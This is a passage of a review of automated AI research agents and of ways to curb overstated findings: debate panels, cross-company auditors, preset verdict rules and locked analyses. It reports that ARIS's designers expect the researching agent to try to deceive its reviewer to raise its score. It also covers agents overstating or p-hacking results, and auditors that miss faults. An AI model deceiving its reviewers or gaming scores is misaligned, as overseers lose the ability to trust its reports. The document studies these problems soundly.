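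The same inspection found no fabricated values in the best papers from the version without debate. This suggests that the registry can prevent fabrication without the panels, at least in the ten papers examined. The finding doesn't show whether those papers overstated their conclusions.

Liu and colleagues also say that the mechanisms interact "super-additively", meaning that removing two of them does more damage than the separate losses combined. This holds for the number of papers finished, which didn't change when debate alone was removed, fell by four without automatic repair, and fell by six without both. It doesn't hold for quality, where the separate losses of 1.37 and 0.79 points add up to 2.16 and removing both lowered the score by 2.15. The quality comparison is also uncertain, because the average for the version without either mechanism covers only the four topics it finished.

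### Real measurements that answered nothing

One of the ten topics, T10, shows how a paper can pass the numeric check and still be useless. The task is to find which cross-validation method works best on small datasets. Cross-validation estimates a model's accuracy by repeatedly holding back part of the data for testing. The measure of comparison is bias, or how far a method's estimates are from the model's true accuracy.

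The automatic system compared eight methods and found a bias of exactly zero with no variation for all of them, a sign that the experiment had failed to distinguish them. An automatic checker detected that the conditions were identical and issued warnings, but the run continued. The system stored 51 kinds of measurement in its registry and wrote a complete paper. The numbers passed the registry check because the zeros were real logged values, although they couldn't show which method was better.

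This run had both debate panels. The hypothesis panel accepted the plan without checking whether the methods would produce different results within the computing budget, and the results panel didn't stop the paper from being written. A Skeptic and a Methodologist can therefore let through a result that a simple program has already flagged, though one case can't show how often this happens. A rule that stopped the run after the checker's warning would have been more reliable here than further discussion.

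The guided system did better on the same topic. It compared nine methods, found differences between them, and stated the limits of the comparison. The pipeline's own quality gate scored its paper 8.0 and the automatic run's paper 4.0. Liu and colleagues partly attribute the improvement to debate, since the Contrarian asked whether the design could detect meaningful differences. But the guidance already included instructions to check this and to keep claims within the logged results. The automatic run had a Contrarian too, so the guidance is the more likely explanation.

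Liu and colleagues tested several schedules of guidance on the ten topics. They wrote the interventions in advance, so no researcher responded to the system as it worked.

| When the system received guidance | Finished papers | Average quality | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 8 of 10 | 4.03 | 25% |
| Three fixed checkpoints | 10 of 10 | 5.03 | 50% |
| Six key decisions (CoPilot) | 8 of 10 | 7.27 | 87.5% |
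| Every phase boundary | 7 of 10 | 4.86 | 43% |
| Every stage | 10 of 10 | 5.19 | 50% |
| Only before the experiments | 8 of 10 | 4.28 | 37.5% |
| Only after the experiments | 6 of 10 | 5.08 | 50% |

Guidance after the experiments is the most relevant to overstating, because it covers the analysis, the draft and the final check. According to Liu and colleagues, it mainly helps match conclusions to the measurements and describe their scope accurately. The automatic system already has a results panel at the analysis stage, so if guidance still improves the claims, some must remain too strong after the panel. Three of six papers were accepted with late guidance and two of eight without any, but these samples are too small to establish this.

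Late guidance also can't rescue an experiment that produced nothing. Across all the schedules, 13 runs failed to produce a valid paper, and 11 stopped at the drafting stage, where the system doesn't write a draft if it has no usable measurement. This check helps prevent fabrication, but it wouldn't stop a weak result or the zeros in T10, because both give the system something to report.

Papers guided at all 23 stages scored about two points lower than CoPilot's, even though they received the same advice at CoPilot's six decisions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the extra approvals added noise. That may be right, but with one run per topic, chance could account for some of the difference.

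### Comparisons by other groups

Developers of rival systems have since tested AutoResearchClaw, and its lead over AI Scientist v2 did not hold up in the one new comparison of the two. In *One Reflection Is Not Enough*, Ma, Chu and colleagues (2026) ran both systems and their own, SAGE, on 12 ARC-Bench topics from five fields. All three used the same underlying model and budgets. Claude Opus 4.8 graded the results without knowing which system had produced them.

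| System | Result Analysis (0–100) | Overall (0–100) | Human rating on machine learning topics (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 34.6 | 52.0 | 5.67 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 39.2 | 48.2 | 4.72 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 21.7 | 24.8 | 3.00 |

Most of this reversal probably comes from unfinished papers. A topic without a paper scored zero, and AutoResearchClaw finished papers on only six or seven of the twelve topics (the accounts of one topic differ). On the topics it finished, its average for Result Analysis would be about 37 to 43, close to AI Scientist v2's average over all twelve.

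Ma and colleagues also seem to have tested a weaker version of AutoResearchClaw than the published one. They used the pipeline they had built SAGE on, with SAGE's recovery method switched off. It attempted at most two refinements per topic and never pivoted, whereas the published system allows ten refinements and two pivots. The result therefore doesn't refute Liu and colleagues' comparison, but it shows how much an "analysis" score can depend on whether the experiments run.

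Three reviewers with doctorates in machine learning provided the human ratings, also without knowing which system had written each paper. Their comments offer some support for the claim about overselling. They found AI Scientist v2's writing clear but criticised it for making overly broad claims from narrow evidence, often a single dataset. They criticised AutoResearchClaw for experiments it hadn't completed or run, and for tables full of placeholders. They still gave AI Scientist v2 the higher rating. A reader who cares most about overstatement might rank the two differently, but the study doesn't score it separately.

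*Claw AI Lab* (2026) describes another multi-agent system, which two AI judges scored higher than AutoResearchClaw on all four topics tested. The average gain was about 16 points out of 100 on three topics and 5 on the fourth. The system's developers attribute the gain to running experiments more reliably. Because both systems use several agents, the comparison can't show whether debate helps, but it's another case in which better execution may have raised a paper's apparent quality.

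*EviGraph* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to counting unsupported claims. The researchers used a language model to extract the claims from each system's papers and check whether the research records supported them. They also checked how many reported experimental values matched those records.

| System | Claims with traceable support | Reported values that match the records |
|---|---|---|
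| EviGraph | 38% | 88% |
| AutoResearchClaw, automatic | 27% | 53% |
| NanoResearch | 14% | 96% |

AutoResearchClaw's 53% is surprisingly low for a system that is supposed to reject numbers it can't match, but its registry check and Ren and colleagues' method may define a match differently. The 27% doesn't mean that the other 73% of its claims were overstated, because the extraction also picked up broad or implied statements that would be hard to trace in any paper. Ren and colleagues say this makes the measure conservative. They also designed EviGraph to do well on this kind of check, just as Liu and colleagues designed their system to do well on their own rubric.

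This test did not include AI Scientist v2, so it can't settle whether AutoResearchClaw overstates less than a single-agent system. Ren and colleagues also list ARC-Bench scores for the automatic version of AutoResearchClaw, but all four are identical to the published scores even though the experiments supposedly used a different model. The scores look copied and shouldn't count as a replication.

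The row for NanoResearch, a system that improves over repeated runs, is the most informative for judging the remedies. Almost all the values NanoResearch reported matched the records, but only one in seven of its claims had traceable support. Even allowing for a strict measure of support, a paper can apparently have accurate numbers and still make many claims that its experiments don't support.

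## Other tests of debate and independent review

Liu and colleagues tested AutoResearchClaw with and without debate but did not match the two versions' computing budgets. Other researchers have compared debate with a simple vote or with a single agent on an equal budget, mostly on questions with known answers, and debate has rarely done better. Debate also works best when the participants make different mistakes, but language models often make the same ones.

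### Debate compared with a vote or a single pass

Du, Li and colleagues proposed the basic debate method in 2023. Several instances of a model answer a question separately, read one another's answers and revise their own, usually over a few rounds. A vote then decides the group's answer. If the group does better than one instance, the improvement may come from the discussion, from having several answers to choose from, or both.

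In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separated these two effects by also taking a vote before any discussion. They used five instances of a small model on seven benchmarks ranging from arithmetic to medicine. With Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy was 72.1% for one instance, 73.8% after two rounds of debate and 76.9% for a vote without debate. With Llama 3.1-8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.3% and 72.4%. Five rounds of debate did worse than two for both models. Qwen's gap between voting and debate comes entirely from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, both methods averaged about 73%.

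Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model in which an agent's belief is a set of counts. Suppose an agent has three counts for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so it gives the right answer with probability 3/5. It reads five answers from agents with the same belief and adds one count for each. On average three of the five are right, which makes the new belief (3 + 3)/(5 + 5), or 3/5 again. The belief is therefore a martingale: it can rise or fall in any one debate, but its expected value stays the same however many rounds follow.

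The theorem assumes that each agent listens to others who are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. The model also leaves out the content of the arguments, since its agents respond only to how many others gave each answer. A wrong answer therefore persuades as well as a right one. In a real debate, an agent could cite evidence that the others can check, which would give them a good reason to change their minds. But the agents' measured accuracy on these benchmarks hardly changed from round to round, so good arguments did not seem to win often enough to raise it much.

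Debate helps if agents are more likely to switch to right answers than to wrong ones. When Choi and colleagues froze each agent's answer as soon as it was correct, Qwen's average rose to about 83%, but this method requires knowing the answers in advance. A practical version, which used the majority's answer as a guide, scored higher than ordinary debate but slightly below the initial vote. Results were mixed when the agents had different professional roles, which is closer to AutoResearchClaw's design. On medical questions, debate scored 84.2% and voting 82.4%, but on school mathematics, debate scored 89.0% and voting 93.7%.

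Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and several kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model generates while it reasons. The questions required the agents to connect several facts. In the debate version, two agents answered separately and criticised each other, then another instance chose the final answer. The table shows average accuracy over four models and two benchmarks.

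| Limit on thinking tokens | Single agent | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% |

Debate generally led only at 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning by either method. The single agent also used far fewer tokens than the limit allowed. In one exception, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model tested, scored 47.0% with debate and 41.9% as a single agent on the harder benchmark at 5,000 tokens.

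Tran and Kiela also argue from information theory that a team has no advantage in principle over a single agent. A message from one agent to another can't contain more information about the right answer than the material it was based on. This holds only if the single agent makes full use of that material. When they replaced 70% of the context with random tokens, a team that worked through the question in steps did better than one agent. A research agent with long, confusing logs may be in a similar position, although this experiment used neither logs nor debate.

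These benchmarks have short, known answers, and judging a research paper is a different task. In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havranek and Irsova (2026) tested something closer to it. They built two debate tools, mad-research and paper-workshop, and expected both to beat a single pass by a frontier model. Researchers ranked three AI reports on their own paper by how useful each was for improving it. The papers were 44 economics meta-analyses, which combine the results of earlier studies. Havranek and Irsova registered the design in advance, hid which system had written each report, and held all the reports to the same length and template.

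The authors preferred the single pass, ranking it on average 0.66 ranks above mad-research (95% interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 ranks above paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95), on a scale where first and last place are two ranks apart. Paper-workshop used roughly thirty times as many tokens as the single pass.

This is good evidence that debate doesn't make feedback more useful to authors, at least for finished meta-analyses in economics. It isn't evidence about overstating, because an author might give a low rank to a report that correctly called the main conclusion too strong. Still, authors who remembered their journal's referee report usually ranked it first and never last, which suggests that they could appreciate criticism.

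AI judges had different preferences from the authors in Havranek and Irsova's experiment. In a separate exercise, three AI judges almost always placed the real referee report last. Gemini, the only judge whose model family had written none of the AI reports, would have ranked paper-workshop above the single pass. The reversal is a reason for caution about studies of debate that rely on AI judges, including ARC-Bench. In *Discuss More, Comment Less* (2026), for example, Claude Fable 5 compared papers revised with and without deliberation among the AI reviewers, and preferred the version with deliberation for overall quality more than 90% of the time.

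### When reviewers make the same mistakes

An extra reviewer helps most if it catches what the others miss. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 30% of overstated claims. If their misses are independent, all three will miss only 2.7% of the claims (0.3³). If they all miss the same claims, the panel will miss 30%, the same as a single reviewer.

Real models fall between these extremes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. This is a little like judging whether a conclusion follows from a result. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

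The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent votes with the formula k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation. The nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes (9/(1 + 8 × 0.391)), and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 2.6. If three reviewers each missed 30% of overstated claims and their errors were this closely correlated, about 12% of the claims would get past all three under a standard model of correlated errors (the beta-binomial).

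The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included pairs on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar pattern on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best model's 90.5%.

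Agreement can also hide a shared mistake in research reports. In *Who Should Verify?*, Bui and Mai (2026) rechecked 48 reports in which a model had calculated the average error of forecasts of Singapore's electricity demand. They compared two ways of choosing the figure to publish: keeping the one the model had quoted, or copying the latest result from its notebook. The two figures agreed in 43 reports, but each method was right in only eight of the 48, so at least 35 of the agreed figures were wrong. Both methods relied on the same model's calculations, so comparing them could reveal a copying error but not a wrong calculation.

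Using reviewer models from different companies should reduce shared errors somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models made more similar errors when they came from the same developer, and also when they were more accurate. Reviewers from different companies may therefore become less independent as they improve.

AI reviewers also tend to raise similar points about a paper. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compared the weaknesses and questions in reviews of 60 papers. The average similarity between reviews of the same paper was 0.84 for AI reviewers and 0.66 for human ones. Three AI reviews may therefore contain much less than three times the useful criticism of one.

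### Reviewers from another company

In most of the research systems that *CrossAudit* (Dong and Chen, 2026) examined, the reviewing agent came from the same model family, or at least the same company, as the agent that did the work. Some newer systems pair models from different companies.

*ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes one such system for machine learning research. By default, a Claude model does the research and a GPT model reviews it, or the other way round. The reviewer receives the file locations and reads the files itself, so that the researching agent's summary doesn't influence it. Before the paper is finished, a reviewer in a new conversation compares its claims with the raw results, looking for problems such as the best seed's result presented as typical or a conclusion broader than the experiments.

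These checks directly target overstatement, but Yang and colleagues support them with reasoning and early experience with the system, not a controlled comparison. They also warn that the researching agent will try to deceive the reviewer to raise its score. The loop ends after four rounds, or earlier if the score passes a threshold (6 out of 10 by default) and the agent has resolved all critical problems. An agent can therefore finish sooner by persuading the reviewer than by collecting better evidence. ARIS's editing stage also removes "unnecessary hedging", which carries the same risk as AutoResearchClaw's anti-hedging rules.

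CrossAudit is a set of rules for supervising a research agent, and it requires an auditor from a different company. A person writes the rulebook, and ordinary programs check whatever they can before the auditor reads anything. The auditor can block the work only by citing a rule, and a person steps in if the agent hasn't fixed the problem after three rounds. The auditor records matters of judgement, including scope, only as advice, so an overly broad conclusion might pass the audit unless the rulebook explicitly forbids it.

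Dong and Chen tried the system on 30 pieces of work containing 43 planted defects, with one run per configuration. When a model from another company later audited their repository, it found a flaw that invalidated the trial's blinding. They accepted the finding and concluded only that models from two companies had read the same rulebook differently. They expect models from different companies to share fewer errors, but they did not measure this.

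*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) measured how many faults CrossAudit's auditor catches. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short programs, and hidden tests determined which were faulty. Without seeing those tests, the auditor, GPT-5.6 Terra, flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs in one reading and 30.0% across eight readings. If the readings had been independent, each with a 10.7% chance of catching a given fault, eight would have caught about 60% (1 − 0.893⁸). Rereading presumably helped less than that because the auditor kept missing the same faults.

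Dong also compared Terra with auditors from Anthropic, the company whose model wrote the programs. The table includes a second experiment on scientific code. All figures are for eight readings.

| Programs | Auditor | Faulty programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs | GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Short programs | A stronger Anthropic model | 3.6% | 3.3% |
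| Scientific code | GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.8% | 36.0% |
| Scientific code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25.9% | 18.0% |

On the short programs, Haiku, the Anthropic auditor, may have been more reluctant than Terra to block work, not worse at finding faults. If every comment counts as a flag, including advice, Haiku flagged 59.1% of the faulty programs and 34.0% of the correct ones, while Terra flagged 34.5% and 19.3%. On scientific code, Terra was clearly better at telling faulty programs from correct ones. But the two models differ in more than their developer and ran with different sampling settings, so the comparison can't establish that using a second company's model caused the difference.

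The auditor's instructions mattered about as much as the choice of auditor. When Dong told Terra to look for what the visible tests didn't cover, it flagged 30.9 percentage points more of the faulty short programs, but also 20.7 points more of the correct ones. Terra also flagged 23 of 25 fabricated results that were wrong in the report, the results file and the log. None of the experiments paired a real result with a conclusion that was too strong, so they don't show how well the auditor would detect overstatement.

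### Different roles and research teams

Eze tried to get independent reviews from a single model by giving its instances opposing instructions. In VerifyAgent, Eze's system, an Advocate searches published research for evidence that supports a claim while a Skeptic looks for objections, and neither sees the other's work. An Arbitrator then marks each claim as supported, contested, refuted or unknown. On 40 hypotheses about AI, VerifyAgent marked 22.0% of claims as contested, compared with 15.4% for a debate in which both sides had the same kind of prompt.

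A single critic marked 20.1% of claims as contested, so most of this gain may not require a debate. Nobody checked which claims really were contested, and a panel could raise the percentage by doubting sound claims. Another automatic check found that 21.7% of VerifyAgent's supported claims were poorly grounded in the passages they cited, compared with 25.9% for the single critic. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.61).

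Eze also replaced a fixed number of rounds with a stopping rule. VerifyAgent stops after a round in which fewer than 10% of claims changed label or moved in confidence by more than 0.10. It used an average of 8.3 model calls, compared with 19.5 for a system with three fixed rounds.

But the test made stopping easy, because Eze's simulated user always replied that it had nothing to add when VerifyAgent asked it to clarify doubtful points. In 36 of 40 runs, no claim changed after the first round, so VerifyAgent stopped after about as many calls as a system limited to one round. Eze defines a run as stopping too early if more than 30% of its claims are unresolved, and 77.5% of the runs did so. The rule saves computation when no new evidence arrives, but whether it leads to more accurate conclusions is unknown.

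A critic can also review an experiment before it runs. In *RTASTE*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers and asked them to propose five small follow-up experiments for each paper. Each model worked once as a single researcher and once as a team. In a team, two instances of the model drafted experiments, a third criticised the drafts, and a fourth chose the final five. Other agents then ran every experiment, and three AI auditors judged the results.

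Out of five proposed experiments, teams averaged 0.71 more that were sound, valuable and new than single researchers did, but the 95% interval (−0.10 to 1.52) includes zero. A set of experiments cost $23.93 with a team and $15.31 with a single researcher. For every $100 spent, single researchers produced 13 good experiments and teams produced 11. The two smallest models gained the most from working in teams, about one more good experiment in five, while Claude Opus 5.5 did as well alone as in a team.

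The teams did set stricter tests. Every proposal included a threshold that the result had to pass, and teams more often required the edge of a confidence interval to pass it, not just the average. They also gave their experiments lower chances of passing. In the invented classifier example, the 0.4-point average would pass a threshold of zero, but the confidence interval, which starts at −1.8, would not. Critics may therefore reduce overstating by raising the standard of evidence before the results are known. Kanke did not have the agents write up their findings, so the effect on their conclusions is untested.

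### Catching overstatement without weakening sound findings

The most direct evidence that a reviewer can catch overstatement comes from five agent-run projects in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026). A reviewer reran the analysis for each first draft and reproduced the numbers every time, and the main problems were in how the drafts interpreted them. One abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned tests that had given different results. In another project, control data with scrambled inputs had produced changes as large as those from the real data. Before seeing the results, the agent had written a rule for when to qualify such a finding, but its abstract reported the improvement without applying the rule.

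The agents accepted 29 of the reviewer's 40 findings in full and the other 11 in part. This shows that criticism can change a paper, although the reviewer did not check the final versions. Because the agents rejected no finding outright, any that were wrong could have led them to weaken a sound claim. The test covered five projects and had no comparison group, so it can't show how often this happens or whether the authoring agent would have found the same problems in a second pass.

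Reviewers sometimes replace right answers with wrong ones. Bui and Mai had Claude Haiku 5.5 answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and justify its answers, and it got 786 right. Two other models, which had each scored 803 working alone, then read its work and gave their own final answers.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98 of 214 | 122 of 786 | 762 |
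| GPT-5.4-mini | 93 of 214 | 66 of 786 | 813 |

Haiku 4.5 corrected slightly more mistakes than GPT-5.4-mini, but it also changed so many right answers to wrong ones that the group would have done better without a review. GPT-5.4-mini, the better reviewer, came from a different company, as advocates of cross-company review would expect, but this is only one pair of models. The result also shows that a critic's value depends on how many right answers it overturns as well as how many errors it finds.

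Bui and Mai propose choosing reviewers by their record on work with verified answers. Their method checks one answer at a time and stops as soon as no other reviewer could overtake the leader by more than a chosen margin. On new questions, the reviewers it chose were on average 2.94 percentage points more accurate than reviewers chosen by how well they scored working alone. Checking every answer did about as well, so the method mainly reduces the checking needed. It did not improve accuracy on a second task, in which three versions of one small model checked calculations.

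A multiple-choice question has one right answer, but a critic of a weak finding may have to choose between "supported" and "inconclusive". An overly cautious critic would reject real effects as well as false ones. An experimenter could measure this directly with simulated data like Liu's return histories, by having a debate panel review the agents' positive conclusions and counting how many true and false ones it rejected. The panel would improve on simple caution only if it rejected a larger share of the false conclusions than of the true ones.

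How often a criticism is wrong also depends on its subject. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on papers without planted errors, 15 in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning, and a panel decided which criticisms were clearly false. For most systems, fewer than 10% were. But among the leading models' criticisms of the mathematics, 30% were clearly false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general criticisms. An objection to the breadth of a conclusion may therefore be more reliable than an objection to the calculation behind it, and an agent that accepts both without checking could weaken a correct result.

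The critic's instructions can create false objections too. In Dong's experiment on scientific code, each program had to perform one step of a larger problem. When the instructions opened with the whole problem, Terra flagged 68.7% of the correct programs, sometimes because the program didn't solve the whole problem. Putting the step first reduced this to 36.0%. A reviewer of research papers could similarly criticise a pilot study for not settling a question it never claimed to settle.

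## Requiring a verdict on each hypothesis, by a rule set in advance

A critic without a stated standard of evidence can reject a sound finding or let a weak one through. Requiring a verdict on each hypothesis makes the decision more definite, but seems to do little by itself to reduce overstatement. Most of the benefit comes from setting the rule for the verdict before anyone sees the results.

### What a verdict has to contain

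A usable verdict has four parts: a prediction, the result that would refute it, the measured effect with its uncertainty, and a label. In the invented classifier example, the agent could predict a gain of at least one percentage point. The label would be "supported" if the whole 95% interval lies above one point, "refuted" if the whole interval lies below it, and "inconclusive" otherwise. The agent measured a gain of 0.4 points with an interval from −1.8 to +2.6, so the label is "inconclusive".

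If the agent runs 40 seeds and gets the same average and spread, the interval is narrower, running from 0.1 to 0.7 points, and the verdict becomes "refuted", although the method seems to help a little. If the agent had predicted only that accuracy would improve, with the threshold at zero, the same 40 runs would support the hypothesis. An agent that picks the threshold after seeing the interval can therefore get either verdict from the same data.

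In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had four models write research proposals on a form that asks for a hypothesis, the smallest test that could settle it, a deciding metric, and the results that would support and refute it. The models named refuting results easily, and in 147 of 180 detailed comparisons an LLM judge rated the two proposals equal on this point. The proposals differed more in whether the experiment was feasible and whether the metric could settle the question. In one pair with almost the same hypothesis, the weaker proposal relied on an overall score that many mechanisms could have raised. Requiring a refuting result made proposals easier to check but no better. Wang and colleagues did not run the experiments, so we don't know whether the models would have accepted a refutation.

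The label "inconclusive" can mean that the evidence was weak or that the experiment did not test the hypothesis. *TianJi-Environ* (2026) describes an AI system for atmospheric research that tested two hypotheses about air pollution. For the first, some measurements changed as predicted, but the effect on ozone was weak. For the second, the simulation lacked the change in black carbon (soot) that the hypothesis was about, so the run had not tested it. More data might settle the first hypothesis, but the second needs a different experiment. AutoResearchClaw's cross-validation study, in which all eight methods showed zero bias, also needed a different experiment.

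A separate validity check can keep a failed run from counting as a failed hypothesis. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) reports a trial in which the researchers checked 13 validity criteria for each of two stages before checking 27 criteria for support. Those 27 criteria required 108 evaluations to pass, and 89 failed. The verdict of "not supported" was therefore clear, but such a strict rule could also reject a true hypothesis. If each evaluation passed 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 108 would pass about a third of the time (0.99^108).

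A complete list of verdicts also makes it harder to leave out failures. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) reports on all ten hypotheses its researchers wrote down before scoring the data. The results supported two, refuted six and partly supported one, and the researchers deferred the last. But the researchers kept the list themselves, so readers have to trust that it is complete and that nobody added a hypothesis after seeing the results.

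Recording an agent's hypotheses as it works can help catch such additions. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) describes a system for agents that repair computer clusters. The system stores each hypothesis an agent states during an investigation and flags any final diagnosis that differs. Before an experiment, its developers also write down what they will do after each possible outcome. They continue if two of three results are significant, release a limited version if the results are mixed, and change direction if there is no effect. They accept that their published claims will sometimes be weaker than the data could support.

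None of this sets the standard of evidence. Liu's agents had to choose one of three verdicts for every dataset, and they still reported effects in 16 to 44% of the histories that contained none.

### Adding a 5% rule to the instructions

Liu then added one sentence to the agents' instructions, telling them to report that their model would beat the benchmark only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, "taking into account every specification you evaluated". The three commercial agents analysed the 110 histories with no signal and the 80 with a 1% signal. For Sol and Terra, the rates without the rule come from Liu's second round of runs.

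| | False positives without the rule (95% interval) | False positives with the rule | Detection without the rule | Detection with the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% (25–43) | 3% (1–8) | 74% (63–82) | 45% (35–56) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% (14–28) | 0% (0–3) | 59% (48–69) | 6% (3–14) |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 41% (32–50) | 1% (0–5) | 71% (61–80) | 15% (9–24) |

In the histories with no signal, a single sentence had a very large effect, changing 100 verdicts from positive to negative and none the other way.

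Whether the rule is worth using depends on how many of the agent's hypotheses are true. Suppose Opus tests 1,000 hypotheses and 200 of them (20%) are real effects as strong as the 1% signal. Without the rule, it reports 148 real effects and 272 false ones, so about 35% of its positive conclusions are true. With the rule, it reports 90 real effects and 24 false ones, so about 79% are true. The rule removes 248 false findings but also 58 true ones. If Opus's false-positive rate under the rule were 8%, the top of its interval, the share of positive conclusions that are true would be 58%.

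Under the same assumption, Terra would report 30 real effects and 8 false ones. Sol reported no false effects in Liu's test, but it would report only 12 of the 200 real ones, which makes it nearly useless for finding effects.

Sol and Terra appear to have been stricter than the instruction required. When Liu set the conventional regression test to a 1% false-positive rate, it detected about 25% of the signals, compared with 6% for Sol and 15% for Terra. At a false-positive rate matching Opus's, the test detected about 39%, compared with 45% for Opus. Liu treats these comparisons as rough, but they suggest that Opus lost only about as much detection as its lower error rate required.

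The added sentence sets a threshold but leaves the agent to choose the test and count its own attempts. Miao and colleagues' example of the unsuitable regression shows that an agent can get both wrong. Training may help with the choice of test. Miao and colleagues trained Fisher-R1, a small open-weight model, on simulated datasets with known answers, including some with no effect, and rewarded it mainly for reporting the right p-value. Fisher-R1 did better than GPT-5.4 on their 425 real-data tasks.

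### Fixing the analysis before the data arrive

An agent can follow a 5% rule exactly and still mislead if it chose the analysis by looking at the result. He and colleagues address this with a procedure called Lock Before Reveal. It divides the participants in a randomised experiment into ten batches and handles each batch in the same order:

1. The system locks the analysis for the batch.
2. It reveals who received the treatment and what happened to them.
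3. It adds the batch's result to the final estimate and never revises it.
4. The agent studies the result and may change the analysis for later batches.

In He and colleagues' experiments with no treatment effect, models that could search over analyses of the complete data reported an effect 9.6 to 12.5% of the time, depending on the model. With the lock, the range was 5.4 to 7.9%, and the average fell from 11.1% to 6.8%. The models' first analyses, which involved no search, had a similar rate of 7.5%, so searching doesn't explain why the locked rate is still above 5%.

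The lock works because chance patterns in one batch don't carry over to the next. An agent with the complete data can report whichever adjustment for background information happens to push the estimate away from zero. The same chance pattern then determines both the choice of analysis and the evidence for it. With the lock, an adjustment that looked good by chance in the third batch can affect only the fourth and later batches, where a separate random draw determines who receives the treatment. Given everything known before a batch is opened, the expected value of its estimate is the true effect in that batch, however the agent chose the analysis. The weighted average over all ten batches is therefore unbiased.

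To check that the order of events was responsible, He and colleagues took the analyses the models had proposed under the lock, reran them on the complete data and reported the most significant one. The false-positive rate returned to between 8.8% and 12.1%.

Unlike Liu's added sentence, the lock doesn't have to make real effects harder to detect. The usual safe method is to search for a better analysis on some of the data and estimate the effect on the rest. Setting aside three of the ten batches for the search widens the confidence interval by about 20% (√(10/7) ≈ 1.20). In He and colleagues' tests, the better analysis only partly made up for this, leaving the intervals 2 to 7% wider than with no adjustment. Their own agent's intervals were 13 to 17% narrower than with no adjustment, because it used every batch both to improve the analysis and as evidence.

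The guarantee requires random assignment with known probabilities, and it covers one effect chosen in advance. An agent that tests ten hypotheses this way still has to correct for the number of tests.

The same problem arises when an agent decides which version of a method to keep. In *Evidence-Gated Research*, Guo (2026) simulated a search for better versions without using language models. A new version replaced the current one only if it was better by a preset margin in two test settings. In one experiment, none of the new versions truly met that standard. A version chosen before looking at the deciding data passed in 0.05% of trials. When the simulation picked the best of 64 variants and judged it on the same data, the pass rate rose to 3.8%. Judging the winner on fresh data lowered the rate to 0.06%. An agent can therefore try any number of variants, provided that the final test uses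 data not used in the search.

Human researchers often commit to a rule in advance through preregistration, which means recording their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, offers a template and argues that conferences, journals and funders should make preregistration standard for studies of how AI agents behave. When an AI agent is the researcher, a dated plan may prove little, because the agent often already has the data and can run the analysis before writing the plan.

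In studies that use a language model to label data, a researcher can similarly try many prompts on an existing model before registering one. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, therefore propose registering the whole procedure and running it on the next eligible model to be released. They tested 11 set-ups on 20 models, using two tasks with no real effect. When a set-up produced a false effect on one model, the effect disappeared on the next in 74% of cases on one task and 73% on the other. The remaining quarter or so may have persisted because models share some biases. With a fixed dataset, the closest equivalent is to withhold part of the data from the agent until it has filed its plan.

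### Letting a fixed procedure decide

A statistical procedure can give the verdict instead of the agent. In *Propose, Don't Judge*, Qu, Chen and Wang (2026) let a language model propose investment factors, which are rules for ranking stocks by expected return. A procedure that the model can't alter, which they call the referee, scores each factor only on market results from after the model submitted it, and decides which factors to accept.

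The referee tests each factor by betting on it, starting with one unit of imaginary capital. Every day, it stakes a fraction λ of the factor's capital on the factor's ranking predicting that day's returns. If the correlation between the ranking and the returns is X, the capital is multiplied by 1 + λX. A factor with no predictive value has an average X of zero or less, so its capital isn't expected to grow. The chance that its capital ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however often anyone checks, so an agent can't raise that limit by waiting for a lucky day to stop.

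When many factors are tested, some would reach 20 by chance, so the threshold is much higher. Qu and colleagues allowed for 2,000 candidates and required 40,000 units (2,000/0.05) to accept a single factor. If several factors qualify together, the threshold for each is 40,000 divided by the number of factors, so two would need 20,000 each.

They compared this referee with three weaker procedures on Chinese stock data, in runs of seven to ten years. The table shows the average number of false acceptances per run. A false acceptance is an accepted factor whose predictive value later fell short of a preset minimum.

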